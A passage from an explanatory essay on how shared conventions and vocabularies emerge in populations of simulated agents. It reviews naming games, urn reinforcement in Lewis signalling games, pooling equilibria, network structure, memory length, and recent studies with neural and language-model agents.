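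A similar argument gives the timing. Early successes come mostly from pairs that have met before. After t conversations, about t of the roughly N²/2 possible pairs have met, so the success rate is about 2t/N². This rate has to reach about 1/√N at the peak, which takes a number of conversations proportional to N^(3/2). Every agent then still needs at least one success to clear its list. Because the success rate stays near 1/√N for a long while, this takes on the order of N^(3/2) more conversations, and slightly longer for the last few agents.

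Success stays close to zero for most of a run, then rises suddenly to 100 per cent once one word pulls ahead of the others. This rise takes a number of conversations proportional to N^(5/4), so it takes up a smaller share of the run in a larger population. Baronchelli and colleagues point out that new words in human languages also tend to spread along an S-shaped curve. That is only weak evidence that this mechanism explains how human conventions form because, as Steels notes, biologists get similar curves from models of competitive growth.

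Words invented earlier are more likely to become the shared word, even though all the words are equally good. In 100,000 runs with 1,000 agents, Baronchelli, Felici and colleagues (2005), in *Self-Organizing Communication In Language Games*, found that a word's chance of winning falls exponentially with the time of its invention, to about a third of its previous value for every 150 conversations of delay. Early words have longer to spread. The agents that first learn them also know few other words, so they are more likely to say them.

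Changing how speakers choose their words helps separate the effect of copying from the effect of success. Barrat, Baronchelli and colleagues (2007), in *Agreement dynamics on interaction networks with diverse topologies*, tried a rule under which speakers always say the word they stored most recently. Every hearer then leaves the conversation ready to repeat the speaker's word. A word loses users exactly as often as it gains them, so its popularity drifts at random. The population still converges because drift eventually carries one word to everybody, but convergence time grows as N² instead of N^(3/2).

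If speakers instead repeat the word that last worked, the time from the memory peak to convergence shortens to about N^1.15. The best rule the group tried combines both rules. Speakers repeat the latest word they heard until their first success, then repeat the word that last succeeded. Convergence time and the peak number of words in the population then both grow as roughly N^1.3. So copying alone can produce a convention, but reacting to success gives the more common word an advantage that copying does not.

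### Who can talk to whom

In real communities, people talk mostly to a limited circle. To see what difference this makes, researchers have placed the agents on networks where each can speak only to its neighbours. The table compares the results.

| Who can meet | Conversations to convergence | Most words stored per agent |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | N^1.5 | grows as √N |
| Neighbours on a line | N^3 | constant |
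| Neighbours on a square grid | N^2 | constant |
| Contacts in a small-world network | about N^1.4 | constant |

Agents on a line keep meeting the same two neighbours, so they agree locally almost at once and rarely need to remember much. In the run that Baronchelli shows, no agent on a line ever stored more than two words. But the population breaks up into stretches, each with its own word, like dialects. Only agents at the borders still hear two words, and the borders move back and forth until one stretch takes over another.

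Barrat and colleagues found that the length of a typical stretch grows as the square root of t/N, the number of conversations per agent. For one stretch to cover the whole line of N agents, t/N must reach about N², so t must reach about N³. On a square grid, a patch only has to grow as wide as one side, √N, so t must reach only about N².

A few long-distance contacts make convergence much faster than on a line. In a small-world network, most links join neighbours, but a small share p lead to random distant agents. Agreement at first spreads as it does on a line. Once a stretch of agents sharing a word reaches a length of about 1/p, it usually contains a shortcut through which the word can reach a distant part of the network. Convergence then takes about as long as when everyone can meet, but no agent has to remember more than a fixed number of words. Random networks, and networks in which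 a few hubs have very many contacts, give much the same result.

The network's structure still matters. Giving each agent more contacts speeds up agreement but lengthens the lists. If an agent's contacts mostly know one another, agreement slows because many conversations stay within the same small circle. It also helps if hubs speak more than they listen. *Non equilibrium dynamics of language games on complex networks* identifies some networks made up of separate communities as the main exception to quick agreement. In these networks, the population can get stuck for a long time before everyone agrees.

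### Why agreement is certain, and under which conditions

Baronchelli and colleagues also prove that a population playing the minimal game always converges if everyone can meet everyone. Suppose that, starting from any state of the population, an agent A with the word "ba" on its list speaks twice in a row to each of the others and says "ba" every time. A hearer who lacks the word stores it the first time, so it is sure to know "ba" the second time, and both agents then delete all their other words. After 2(N − 1) conversations, "ba" is the only word left.

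This sequence is unlikely but always possible. Each pair always has some chance of being the next to talk. Each agent invents at most one word, because its list is never empty afterwards. No list can therefore hold more than N words, so A always has at least a 1 in N chance of picking "ba". If p is the smallest probability of such a sequence, the chance that the population has still not agreed after k stretches of 2(N − 1) conversations is at most (1 − p)^k, which shrinks towards zero as k grows. Once everyone has the same single word, the rules cannot introduce another.

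The proof gives no useful estimate of how long agreement takes. With four agents, each conversation can pair a speaker and a hearer in twelve ways. After the first exchange in the table, the chance that A speaks in all of the next six conversations, twice to each of the others in one fixed order, is 1 in 12⁶, or about 1 in 3 million. The group in the table agreed after five more exchanges without any such sequence.

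The argument also works on any connected network, because an agent that has adopted "ba" can pass it on to its neighbours in the same way. Communities that get stuck will therefore still agree eventually. Even agents that delete their losing words after only one success in ten would agree eventually, though by the earlier count a large population of them stays divided. In a population that large, the lucky sequence that leads to agreement may take impractically long to occur.

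The certainty also requires a finite population. New agents cannot keep joining forever, and no agent can mishear a word or invent another one later. Full agreement is impossible if two agents refuse to give up different words. DeVylder and Tuyls, in *How to Reach Linguistic Consensus*, give a separate proof for a broader mathematical model of naming games, without the usual assumption that an agent samples other agents' words infinitely often in each interval of time.

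### What the programmer supplies

Besides the rule for dropping losing words, the programmer gives the agents a scene that both can see, certainty about which object they are naming, and honest reports of success. Steels's book uses an example from Quine to show how hard it is to be certain what a word names. An anthropologist hears someone say "gavagai" as a white rabbit runs past. The word might mean the rabbit, its colour or its running, and pointing wouldn't settle the matter. In the naming-game simulations, Steels avoids the problem by giving every agent the same perceptions and categories and by letting the hearer learn the speaker's meaning directly. He wrote in 2000 that simulations in which agents have access to each other's meanings violate an assumption he called "no-telepathy".

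His Talking Heads experiment removed this help. Pairs of robotic cameras in several cities were aimed at coloured shapes on a whiteboard. Software agents travelled between the cities over the internet and used the cameras to play a guessing game. The speaker described one shape in one or more words, and the hearer pointed to the shape it thought was meant. If the guess was wrong, the speaker pointed to the right one. The hearer still had to work out whether a word referred to the shape's colour, size or position, and each agent developed its own categories for these during play.

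The first series ran for four months in 1999. Just under 2,000 agents played 400,000 games and created about 8,000 words, though eight of these accounted for roughly 80 per cent of use. For "left", the agents settled on "wogglesplat". The success rate mostly stayed between 70 and 80 per cent, despite a constant stream of new agents and frequent technical trouble.

This is good evidence that agents can reach a shared vocabulary under harder conditions, but it isn't a clean test, because members of the public could teach words to the agents they had created. "Rouge" became the usual word for red, though "gauche" and "links", the French and the German or Dutch for "left", lost to "wogglesplat". Success also guarantees less in this game, because two agents can pick the same shape while taking the word to mean different things. Steels had noted in 1998 that such differences can go unnoticed until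 a new object fits one meaning but not the other.

The experiment also accidentally suggested how much depends on feedback. In its first days, success fell and the vocabulary disintegrated. The team then discovered that the code meant to let a hearer register where the speaker was pointing didn't work at all. Within hours of the fix, the agents in Paris were quickly building a successful vocabulary. Steels thought the fault might explain the collapse, but the team had also improved the lighting, simplified the scenes and corrected another error, so the recovery can't be attributed to the repair alone.

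In the minimal game, the speaker needs no feedback, because the agents can reach one vocabulary even if only hearers delete words. Baronchelli warns that this probably holds only because no word in that game ever has two meanings. In the ordinary version, where both agents delete words, the hearer must report truthfully whether it knows the speaker's word. If it falsely claimed to know the word, the speaker would delete all its other words and keep one that the hearer still lacked.

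## How far does learning from success and failure alone get?

Steels's agents learn what a word means because another agent points, and they copy words from one another. In the lantern game, the sexton and Paul Revere can neither point nor copy, and each finds out only whether the warning was right. Simple reinforcement uses little of that information, since each player adds a ball after a success and changes nothing after a failure.

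### From one lucky warning to a code

A first success on a land night raises each player's chance of matching one lantern with land from one in two to two in three. Suppose the next success comes on a sea night. It can happen in two ways:

- The sexton hangs two lanterns and Revere reads them as sea. This has probability 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4.
- The sexton hangs one lantern, and Revere happens to read it as sea although he now leans towards land. This has probability 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6.

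The first way is one and a half times as likely, and it gives sea a signal of its own. The players then succeed with probability 5/9, about 56 per cent, on either kind of night. The second way returns them to 50 per cent, because one lantern now suggests land and sea equally.

Argiento and colleagues proved that this slight tilt is enough. Sender and receiver always add matching balls, so four counts describe the whole game: *a* for land with one lantern, *b* for land with two, *c* for sea with one and *d* for sea with two. The quantity *ad* − *bc* starts at 1 × 1 − 1 × 1 = 0. Whenever it is zero, the sexton hangs one lantern equally often in both states, so Revere can infer nothing from his signals. After the first success it is 2 × 1 − 1 × 1 = 1. When the counts are expressed as shares of all the balls, this quantity moves further from zero on average, in whichever direction it has started.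 The share of successful plays approaches 100 per cent with probability 1, and the two signalling systems are equally likely to emerge.

The proof covers two equally likely states and sets no limit on how long learning takes. In Barrett's simulations of this game, players usually succeeded more than 99.9 per cent of the time after a million plays, but three runs in 1,000 were still below 80 per cent and took longer to succeed reliably.

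### Stuck at two-thirds

In Lewis's version of the story, the soldiers may also stay at home. If the sexton has a third signal, three lanterns, learning is no longer guaranteed to produce a signalling system. Barrett ran larger games 1,000 times each, with a million plays per run. Players got stuck before reaching a signalling system in 9.6 per cent of runs with three states, 21.9 per cent with four and 59.4 per cent with eight.

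They were stuck in pooling equilibria, where one signal stands for several states. Barrett and Zollman (2008), in *The Role of Forgetting in the Evolution and Learning of Language*, describe the three-state case, which looks like this with lanterns:

| Soldiers | Sexton hangs | Revere warns | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Come by land | one | land or sea, equally often | ½ |
| Come by sea | one | land or sea, equally often | ½ |
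| Stay at home | two or three, equally often | at home | 1 |

The players succeed two-thirds of the time, twice as often as by guessing. Neither can improve on this alone. If the sexton starts hanging two lanterns for an attack by sea, Revere takes them to mean that the soldiers are at home, so every sea warning fails and the success rate drops to one half. If Revere starts reading two lanterns as sea, he is wrong whenever he sees them, because the sexton hangs two only when the soldiers are at home, and the rate again drops to one half. If Revere always read one lantern as land, he would be right every land night and wrong every sea night, and the rate would stay at two-thirds. To do better, the sexton has to start using two lanterns for sea at about the time Revere starts reading them that way.

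Luck could bring this about, since the urns never lose their original balls, but it soon becomes very unlikely. In one of Barrett's stuck runs, with the labels changed to match the table, the sexton's land urn ended up with about 206,000 balls for one lantern and one ball for each of the other signals. Revere's urns for two and three lanterns held about 186,000 and 147,000 balls for "at home", and one ball each for land. The chance of a successful land warning with either of those signals was about 1 in 17 billion. Waiting longer doesn't help much. With four states, 19 out of 100 runs were still stuck after 100 million plays.

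Hu, Skyrms and Tarrès (2011), in *Reinforcement learning in signaling game*, proved that learning can end permanently in pooling, with any number of states and signals. A state can end up with several signals, or a signal with several states, but no link between a state and a signal can be part of both patterns. Every arrangement that follows this rule and uses every state and signal has some chance of being the final one. With three states and three signals, there are six such signalling systems and nine such pooling arrangements.

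The theorem also disproves Barrett's conjecture that players with enough signals never end up with a success rate below 50 per cent. He had never seen it happen, but with eight states, one signal could come to stand for seven of them while the other seven signals all stand for the eighth. Those players would succeed only a quarter of the time. Such an outcome must be very rare, because none of Barrett's 1,000 eight-state runs fell below 50 per cent.

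Pooling is much more common when some states come up more often than others, as they usually do in real conversation. Barrett ran the three-state game 100 times with each of several sets of probabilities. Players reached a signalling system in 92 runs when the states were equally likely, in 69 when the probabilities were 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, in 12 when they were 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, and in none when they were 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8. When the soldiers stay at home 80 per cent of the time, players can do well while using several signals for "at home", and simple reinforcement has no penalty to discourage this.

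### Better rules and their costs

The easiest remedy is to supply extra signals. In sets of 200 runs, one extra signal cut Barrett's failure rate in the three-state game from 12 per cent to 1.5 per cent, and with two extra signals no run failed. But the resulting language has synonyms, and somebody has to provide the extra signals.

Another remedy is to punish failure by removing a ball of the drawn kind, as long as one of that kind remains. The table shows the share of Barrett's runs that ended at or near a signalling system.

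| Balls added after success | Balls removed after failure | Four states | Eight states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 78% | 41% |
| 3 | 1 | 90% | 77% |
| 2 | 1 | 96% | 89% |
| 1 | 1 | 99% | 19% |

Punishing failure helps agents drop habits that work only part of the time. But the amount of punishment that works best with four states is far too much with eight, because early guesses then fail seven times out of eight and the agents lose balls faster than successes can add them. A learner would have to know roughly how many states there are before choosing how strongly to punish failure.

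In one of the rules Barrett and Zollman used to study forgetting, old experience fades by a fixed fraction on each play. Psychologists developed the rule to fit human choices. Barrett and Zollman tested it on the hard mixture of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8. With 0.1 per cent fading per play, 36 per cent of runs failed to reach a success rate of 93 per cent. With 1 per cent fading, every run reached it, and the average success rate was 98.6 per cent. With 30 per cent fading, every run reached it but the average was only 93.7 per cent, because the fading that removes bad habits also keeps removing part of the code.

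An extreme version of learning from success and failure is win-stay/lose-randomize, in which players keep whatever worked last time for a given state or signal and choose again at random after a failure. Barrett and Zollman proved that two such players reach a signalling system with probability 1, for any number of states and however unequal their probabilities. The players settle permanently only in an arrangement without failures, and some series of lucky changes leads there from any other arrangement. But the rule is vulnerable to error, because a single misread lantern makes both players abandon a working habit, which causes more failures. Players who wait for several failures in a row before changing are much steadier, as *The efficacy of human learning in Lewis-Skyrms signaling games* (2021) shows for win-stay/lose-shift with inertia.

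Learners can also weaken the rivals of a successful link, which psychologists call lateral inhibition. Steels's later agents did this by lowering the scores of competing words. Barrett and Zollman's results suggest how much the treatment of rivals matters. In an ordinary three-state game, average success was 99.5 per cent when only the chosen option gained, but 82 per cent when each unchosen option received a fifth of the reward. Inhibition is more demanding than urn learning, because a success must also change the chances of options the learner didn't choose. Shearer, in *Coordination Games with Sequential Stochastic Learning and Language Emergence*, produces the same effect without a separate step by replacing the single draw from an urn with a series of yes-or-no decisions. He proves that players using his rule always reach an optimal system when there are as many signals as states, whatever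 the states' probabilities.

So pooling is mostly a problem with one rather crude rule. That helps the possibility claim, but it also means that "reinforcement learning" covers rules with very different prospects, so evidence for one isn't evidence for the rest.

### From two players to 125,000

The sexton always sends and Revere always receives, whereas people who share a language do both, with many partners. Lipowska and Lipowski (2018), in *Emergence of linguistic conventions in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, put urn learners into populations of up to 125,000, when comparable studies had used about 30 agents or fewer. Their simplest version has one object, and every agent starts with the same words, each with a weight of 1. When a speaker says a word, the speaker and listener both add 1 to its weight. No exchange can fail, so this is closer to label matching with a long memory than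 to learning from success.

The result depends on how strongly the agents favour the heavier word. Their chance of saying a word is proportional to its weight raised to a power, α. When α is 1, as in the ordinary urn, agents say a word with 60 per cent of the weight 60 per cent of the time. It then gets 60 per cent of the new weight, so its share doesn't grow. In the simulations, agents choosing between two words developed no lasting preference. When α is 2, they say the same word 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.16) = 69 per cent of the time, so its share grows. In simulations where any agent could meet any other, the whole population soon used one word.

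On a square grid, even agents with α = 2 settled into patches that used different words and then stopped changing. In the naming game, by contrast, borders between patches keep moving until everyone uses the same word. Urn learners accumulate so much weight that an old agent can hardly change its habits. On random networks, agents reached agreement when they had ten contacts on average, but not when they had two or three.

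With several objects, the hearer has to guess which one the speaker means, and the weights grow only if the guess is right. Lipowska and Lipowski gave 10,000 agents ten objects to name. With 50 available words, nearly every exchange eventually succeeded, and each object had one dominant word. With 30 words, the success rate stayed well below that, and the language kept both synonyms and words with more than one meaning. Extra words helped here, as extra signals had helped Barrett's pairs. Ordinary reinforcement with α = 1 also led to near-perfect success with 50 words, but it took about ten times as long. The results differ from the one-object version because guesses can now be wrong, so a confusing word is reinforced less.

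Occasionally adding new agents also helped. When Lipowska and Lipowski replaced the speaker with a new agent in one turn out of 10,000, the population with 30 words ended up with a clear word for each object. On the grid, the patches started growing again, provided α was above 1. Replacing agents removes old associations from a population, much as forgetting removes them from an individual. Steels's vocabulary broke down when new agents arrived too fast, so the benefit must depend on the rate.

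Lipowska and Lipowski concede that an α above 1 is hard to justify for language. They offer an analogy with social networks, whose value may grow with the square of the number of users. The analogy is a reason to explore the assumption, but it doesn't show that speakers favour common words so strongly.

### Learners with neural networks

Urn learners choose from a short list. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network turns what an agent sees into actions, and training makes rewarded actions more likely. Köster, McKee and colleagues used this method in *Model-free conventions in multi-agent reinforcement learning with heterogeneous preferences* (2020) to test whether habit could produce conventions in a complicated world. A "model-free" agent learns what its actions tend to be worth without using a model of the world to plan ahead.

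Their 24 agents, each with its own network, moved around a grid containing 685 berry plants in five colours. A ripe berry was worth 1 point, or 2 if it was the agent's favourite colour. Agents could recolour unripe berries and zap one another out of the game for a while. Berries ripened much faster when many others had the same colour, so everyone would do best if one colour filled the map, but the agents had different favourites and were not told any of this.

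When the map began entirely yellow, agents with four different favourite colours left it that way. When it began as an even mixture, four groups of six agents mostly undid one another's planting, and no colour got far ahead. Even when all 24 agents shared a favourite colour, that colour's share of the plants stalled at about 58 per cent. Past that point, each agent did better by eating than by planting for everyone's benefit.

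The clearest convention emerged in a longer run with groups of 11, 5, 4 and 4. Each group first planted its favourite colour. The blue group then switched to red, the largest group's favourite, and the yellow group later did the same. Both groups went against their own preferences because red had become the colour worth supporting. In another test, with equal groups, making one colour brighter was enough for it to win, much as people can solve a coordination problem by choosing the salient option.

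The designers gave the agents no model of one another, but an agent could see nearby players, whose colour showed what they had last planted. The agents could therefore respond to others' behaviour without any built-in notion of what others expected. Köster and colleagues also trained 12 networks and drew 24 players from them at random for each episode, so that the majority taste kept changing. But the agents didn't learn to identify the new majority and support its colour, as a planner could have done.

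Agents can understand one another without always using the same symbols. In *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication*, Toquebiau, Botoko Ekila and colleagues (2026) trained populations of 10 to 1,000 networks to pick out a colour or picture for one another with a single symbol. Every agent both spoke and listened, and none had access to another's internal workings. A speaker learned only from success. A listener also found out the right answer after a failure, and in most versions it learned to imitate the speaker's choice of symbol. Without imitation, 98.6 per cent of exchanges succeeded, but two agents describing the same scene used the same symbol only 68.4 per cent of the time. With some imitation, success was 97.4 per cent and agreement rose to 82.7 per cent.

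Being understood gave these agents, like Steels's later ones, little reason to prefer the same word as one another. Label matching produced much of the missing agreement but slightly reduced their success. Listeners that didn't imitate were still told the right answer, so the experiment doesn't show what agents would achieve by learning from success and failure alone.

Other researchers now define a convention by which agents work well together. *ConventionPlay* (2026), which concerns training agents to cooperate with unfamiliar partners, treats a convention as a set of strategies. Two strategies earn high rewards together if their conventions are compatible and low rewards if they are not. The method finds conventions by pairing separately trained agents and comparing their scores. An adaptable agent can belong to several conventions, and some conventions earn higher rewards than others.

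The lantern game shows why such a test is useful. If many separate pairs learn by simple reinforcement, about half will come to use one lantern for land and the rest will use it for sea. Every pair will look equally competent when its own members play together. But when sextons from some pairs play with Reveres from others, about half of the new pairings will get nearly every warning wrong.

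## Can a large population converge if no member knows anything about the group?

Pairs who learn the lantern game in isolation often can't understand players from other pairs. In a community, people change partners, and a shared code has to work even between members who have never met. Lewis thought common knowledge made this possible. Barr set out to show that agents who knew nothing about their community as a whole could develop such a code too. He built on two earlier results about simpler conventions, such as which side of the road to drive on.

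### Hearing about a few recent meetings

The economist Peyton Young published one of these results in *The Evolution of Conventions* (1993). His model draws players at random from a large population each round. Each player learns what players did in some of the recent rounds and makes the choice that would do best against that behaviour.

*Evolution of Social Conventions* (2011), a chapter of university lecture notes, applies the model to drivers with no rule about which side of the road to use. Suppose the society remembers its last ten meetings between two drivers, which involve twenty choices, and each new driver hears about three of those meetings, or six choices. At first some drivers hear mostly "left" and others mostly "right", and the balance drifts at random. If the number of remembered "rights" ever falls below three, no sample of six can be half "right", so every driver from then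 on chooses left. The remaining "rights" soon drop out of the society's memory, and the convention is permanent.

Young's proof works only if the samples leave out enough of the record. Bokrantz (2010), in *Nash equilibrium selection by convention*, gives a case in which complete information prevents coordination. Two drivers meet at a narrow bridge and get across only if exactly one of them yields. Every driver knows the whole record, and in every past meeting both drivers did the same thing. Because Bokrantz chooses payoffs that never leave a driver indifferent, the two drivers make the same choice again, and the next pair does no better. Drivers who have heard about different meetings can reach different conclusions, and then one yields while the other goes.

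Young also let players make occasional mistakes, so no convention is permanent. In the smallest version in the lecture notes, the society remembers two meetings and each driver picks the wrong side 5 per cent of the time. In the long run, the remembered choices are all "left" about 40 per cent of the time and all "right" about 40 per cent of the time, with sudden switches between the two.

Mistakes can also favour the worse of two conventions. In Bokrantz's example, two hunters each go after a stag or a hare. A stag hunter gets 4 if the other hunter joins in and nothing otherwise. A hare hunter gets 3 if the other goes after the stag and 2 if both hunt hares. Hunting stag is the better choice only for someone who thinks the other is more than two-thirds likely to join in, so it takes fewer mistakes to switch a group from stags to hares than from hares to stags. When mistakes are very rare,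 the group spends nearly all its time hunting hares, although everyone would get more from hunting stags together.

Young's players have no common knowledge, but they know the payoffs, hear how strangers have behaved, and respond to what they expect others to do. His model keeps only the lowest of Lewis's levels of expectation.

### Relying on one's own results

Shoham and Tennenholtz (1997), in *On the emergence of social conventions*, removed even the reports about strangers. They had in mind cases such as factory robots that must all choose the same one of two attachments. The attachments were invented after the robots were built, so the designer couldn't have told the robots which to use. Each robot has only the record of its own choices and how they turned out.

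In Shoham and Tennenholtz's simplest game, two agents each pick one of two options. Both gain 1 if the picks match and lose 1 if they don't. Under a rule called highest cumulative reward, an agent adds up what each option has earned it over recent meetings and switches if the other option has the higher total. Shoham and Tennenholtz proved that all agents in a population following this rule will eventually use the same option and never leave it.

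In this game, the rule is equivalent to label matching, so an agent that attends only to its own rewards behaves exactly like one that copies the majority of its partners. An agent that picks A and gains 1 knows that its partner picked A. If it loses 1, its partner picked B. A's total is therefore the number of partners who picked A minus the number who picked B, counted over the meetings in which the agent itself picked A. B's total is the reverse, counted over the other meetings. A's total is higher than B's exactly when the agent's partners have picked A more often overall. With three or more options the two rules differ, because an agent that fails to match can no longer tell which option its partner picked.

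Shoham and Tennenholtz also proved that no local rule of this kind can guarantee agreement among n agents in fewer than on the order of n log n meetings. An agent that starts with the losing option can't change until it has met another agent. If 100 agents meet in random pairs, it takes about 260 meetings on average before every agent has taken part in one.

### Why Barr wanted another test

Agreeing on words is harder than agreeing on an option, because a word also has to be distinguishable from the words for other things, and a listener can misinterpret it. Clark and Marshall had argued that this kind of ambiguity forces people to rely on common ground. Barr doubted this, partly because of experiments that he and the psychologist Boaz Keysar had worked on. In one, listeners considered objects even though they had clear evidence that the speaker didn't know about them. Barr asked why people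 don't constantly misunderstand one another if they often neglect common ground.

Earlier simulations had produced shared words without common knowledge, but Barr thought they were a poor test of Lewis because agents that have met everybody don't need to generalise to strangers. Some of these models had only 5 to 15 agents and another had 30, and the runs were long enough for every agent to meet every other several times. In Steels's group of five, each pair had talked roughly 300 times by the time the last word settled. Barr also objected that the tally Steels's agents kept for each word could effectively track how common the word was in the group.

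### Four forms and four meanings

Each agent in Barr's game has a code that links four meanings to four words. There are 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 one-to-one codes, and the population has converged when every agent uses the same one. In each epoch, the program pairs each speaker with a listener. The speaker sends its word for each of the four meanings in random order, and the listener decodes each word. Both find out whether the listener was right, but after an error neither learns which meaning the other linked to the word.

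The agents do not point or directly copy their partners' words. Barr likens his account to the alignment that psychologists observe in conversation, but his agents learn only from success and failure. He gave them two learning rules.

In one, which he calls Reinforcement Learning, each agent is a tiny neural network. The four meanings are the points of a compass: (0, 1), (1, 0), (0, −1) and (−1, 0). Each word has two adjustable weights, which amount to an arrow on the same compass. A speaker uses the word whose arrow best matches the direction of its meaning, and a listener picks the meaning closest to the word's arrow. The agents then adjust all four arrows. If *w* is one of a word's weights and *m* is the matching coordinate of the meaning, the new weight is:

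| Result | Word just used | The other three words |
|---|---|---|
| Success | *w* + 0.76(*m* − *w*) | *w* − 0.16(*m* − *w*) |
| Failure | *w* − 0.16(*m* − *w*) | *w* + 0.16(*m* − *w*) |

Suppose a word's arrow is at (0.6, 0.8), which is 53 degrees away from the meaning (1, 0). One successful use for that meaning brings the arrow to 12 degrees away, while a failure moves it to 60 degrees away. A success also pushes the other words away from the meaning. Only 24 per cent of the successful word's old weight survives, so the agent loses most of what it had learned about that word. In Barrett's urns, by contrast, each new ball counts for less as the urn fills up.

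Barr expected critics to say that a network's accumulated learning amounts to keeping statistics on the community, so he added a rule called Stay-Switch that let him set exactly how much of the past an agent uses. A Stay-Switch agent always has one of the 24 one-to-one codes and a limited memory of how well each word has worked. It keeps its code after a success, but after a failure it may swap the failed word with the word that has the worst record. The probability of a swap is the share of the failed word's remembered uses that failed.

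Suppose an agent's word for hares, "toma", has just failed and has failed in three of its four remembered uses. The chance of a swap is 75 per cent. If the agent swaps and the word with the worst record is "gavu", its word for deer, it will call hares "gavu" and deer "toma". It then clears its memory of how both words performed.

### When anyone can meet anyone

Barr ran the networks 100 times at each of several population sizes, with every agent equally likely to meet every other, and all of the runs converged. Populations of 100 took about 92 epochs and populations of 10,000 took 178. An agent has one partner per epoch, so in the largest populations each agent met less than 2 per cent of the others before they all used the same code. The share of agents using the winning code grew slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. Schelling had found this kind of S-shaped curve in models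 of people who join in only when enough others have. Barr's networks produced it without any agent observing how many others had joined.

Meeting only 2 per cent of the population limits an agent less than it might seem. How much one can learn about a group from a random sample depends mostly on the size of the sample, and hardly at all on the fraction of the group it covers. A pollster who questions 178 people at random can estimate an opinion's popularity to within about 7 percentage points, whether the town has 10,000 residents or 10 million. Barr's agents also met a random sample, and he acknowledges that this may be ideal for generalising. His case is stronger because the networks, unlike a pollster who counts every answer, retain little of what they sample. Each success replaces 76 per cent of a weight.

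Stay-Switch did much worse. Barr tried every memory size from one to ten, then 500 and 1,000. Populations of 100 agents converged fastest when each agent used only the current interaction and the two before it. With memories of 500 or 1,000, no population of 100 converged within the limit of 10,000 epochs. Populations of 500 converged only with a memory of two, after 867 epochs on average. Populations of 1,000 and 10,000 never converged with any memory size he tried.

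Barr wasn't sure why the two rules differed so much. He suggested that a network can move gradually between codes and so register small changes in the population, while a Stay-Switch agent has to jump from one complete code to another.

### When agents mostly meet their neighbours

People don't pick their partners at random, so Barr also scattered 1,000 agents over a flat map and made two agents less likely to meet the farther apart they were. He varied how quickly the chance of meeting fell with distance, so a typical agent had between 3 and 27 different partners over 100 epochs, depending on the setting. He stopped the runs after 1,000 epochs.

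| Typical number of partners | Stay-Switch | Networks |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | not the best setting | no runs converged |
| 9 | 85% converged, after 280 epochs on average | fewer than with 27 partners |
| 27 | 44% converged, after 526 epochs on average | 40% converged, after 302 epochs on average |

Stay-Switch had never worked in a population of 1,000 when anyone could meet anyone, but it usually did when agents kept meeting the same few partners. Barr's explanation is that a new code needs a critical mass of users before it can spread, and agents with the same few partners can build that mass locally. In a large, mixed population, an agent that has just agreed with one partner will probably never meet that partner again, and the next stranger is likely to undo the agreement.

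Smaller neighbourhoods made it harder for the networks to converge. They always converged when their partners came from the whole population, but even with 27 partners, the best neighbourhood size, most runs were still divided after 1,000 epochs.

Populations that didn't converge divided into regions that each had their own code, which Barr calls dialects. Smaller neighbourhoods produced more and smaller dialects. Dialects in the corners of the map lasted longest, because they had outsiders on fewer sides, and they tended to absorb the dialects in the middle. Many Stay-Switch runs were still consolidating when they ended. With 27 partners, they were down to 12 codes with more than ten users each, and the number was falling.

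A population with dialects can still communicate quite well. Two agents with codes chosen at random from the 24 agree on one word in four on average. Two different codes can agree on at most two of the four words, because changing one word in a one-to-one code means changing another. Barr found that neighbouring dialects resembled one another, so agents near a border still understood a good part of what they heard.

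The spatial runs are a better answer to Lewis than the 10,000 networks, since an agent with nine partners meets only a small, unrepresentative sample of the 1,000. Most Stay-Switch populations in which agents had nine partners still settled on one code. Other models suggest this won't always happen. In *Minimal Requirements for the Emergence of Learned Signaling*, Spike, Stadler and colleagues (2016) compared several kinds of learner in a common framework and found that agents on a sparse grid often settled into separate local conventions under settings that had produced full agreement when any agent could meet any other.

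### Why a shorter memory can help

Shoham and Tennenholtz had already found that "it pays to forget". They tested each memory rule in 4,000 runs of 800 meetings among 100 agents, and counted the runs in which more than 85 per cent of the agents agreed. There were 3,010 such runs when agents remembered everything, and 3,298 when each agent cleared its memory every time it changed options. Agents did best when they counted only the last 2n to 3n meetings in the whole population of n agents, which is about four to six of an agent's own meetings. With a window of 3n, all the agents agreed in fewer than 3n log n meetings, close to the theoretical limit.

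Old experience misleads agents because the group has since changed. Suppose an agent has heard "ku" 60 times and "ba" 40 times, and everyone else has since switched to "ba". If the agent uses its whole history, it needs to hear "ba" 21 more times before it switches. If it uses only its last four conversations, it switches after three. Until then, it keeps saying "ku" to others, which biases their records towards the old word too. Barr describes the agents as shooting at a moving target, and concludes that their memory should be about as long as the group takes to change.

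Spike and colleagues reach the same conclusion for urn learners. They ran 10,000 simulations of ten agents with five meanings and five signals. With simple reinforcement and unlimited memory, no run reached a perfect code. When each agent could store only the last 35 associations, every run did. Shortening the memory further sped up agreement, but below about 25 associations, agents could no longer retain a complete code. Gradually replacing old agents with new ones also worked. Early associations are mostly accidental, and an agent that never loses them keeps giving them weight.

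Longer memory also slows agreement among language models that play naming games with their recent meetings listed in the prompt. *Who Is the Influencer?* reports that in groups of 3 to 24 models, the number of interactions needed for agreement grows as the memory length raised to a power between 0.6 and 0.9. Doubling the memory therefore multiplies that number by about 1.5 to 1.9.

According to *Who Is the Influencer?* (2026), this is probably because each new interaction replaces only one memory entry, so a longer memory takes longer to overwrite.

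Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026), in *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, gave 16 language-model agents three contacts each and let them remember their last two, five or ten interactions. On well-mixed networks, the share of matching choices at the end of a run fell from 99.6 per cent with a memory of two to 85.2 per cent with a memory of ten. On more tightly clustered networks, agents with a longer memory settled sooner, after 190 rounds instead of 926, but with more competing conventions than the short-memory agents had.

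Only some kinds of forgetting help, though. When Shoham and Tennenholtz wiped every agent's memory at regular intervals, agreement slowed down, and more frequent wiping slowed it further. Regular wiping worked better than keeping a full history only when agents reconsidered their choice about every 100 meetings or less often.

Barr also argued that trying to use common knowledge might sometimes work against a convention, because common knowledge is a kind of global knowledge and his agents did worse when they could track more of the population. But his long-memory agents had a longer record of the group's past, not more knowledge of its present state. If someone announced after each epoch which of the 24 codes had the most users, and every agent adopted it, the population would converge at once. The simulations are good evidence that stale experience does harm, but they don't test the effect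 of up-to-date knowledge of the group.

### How much depends on the design

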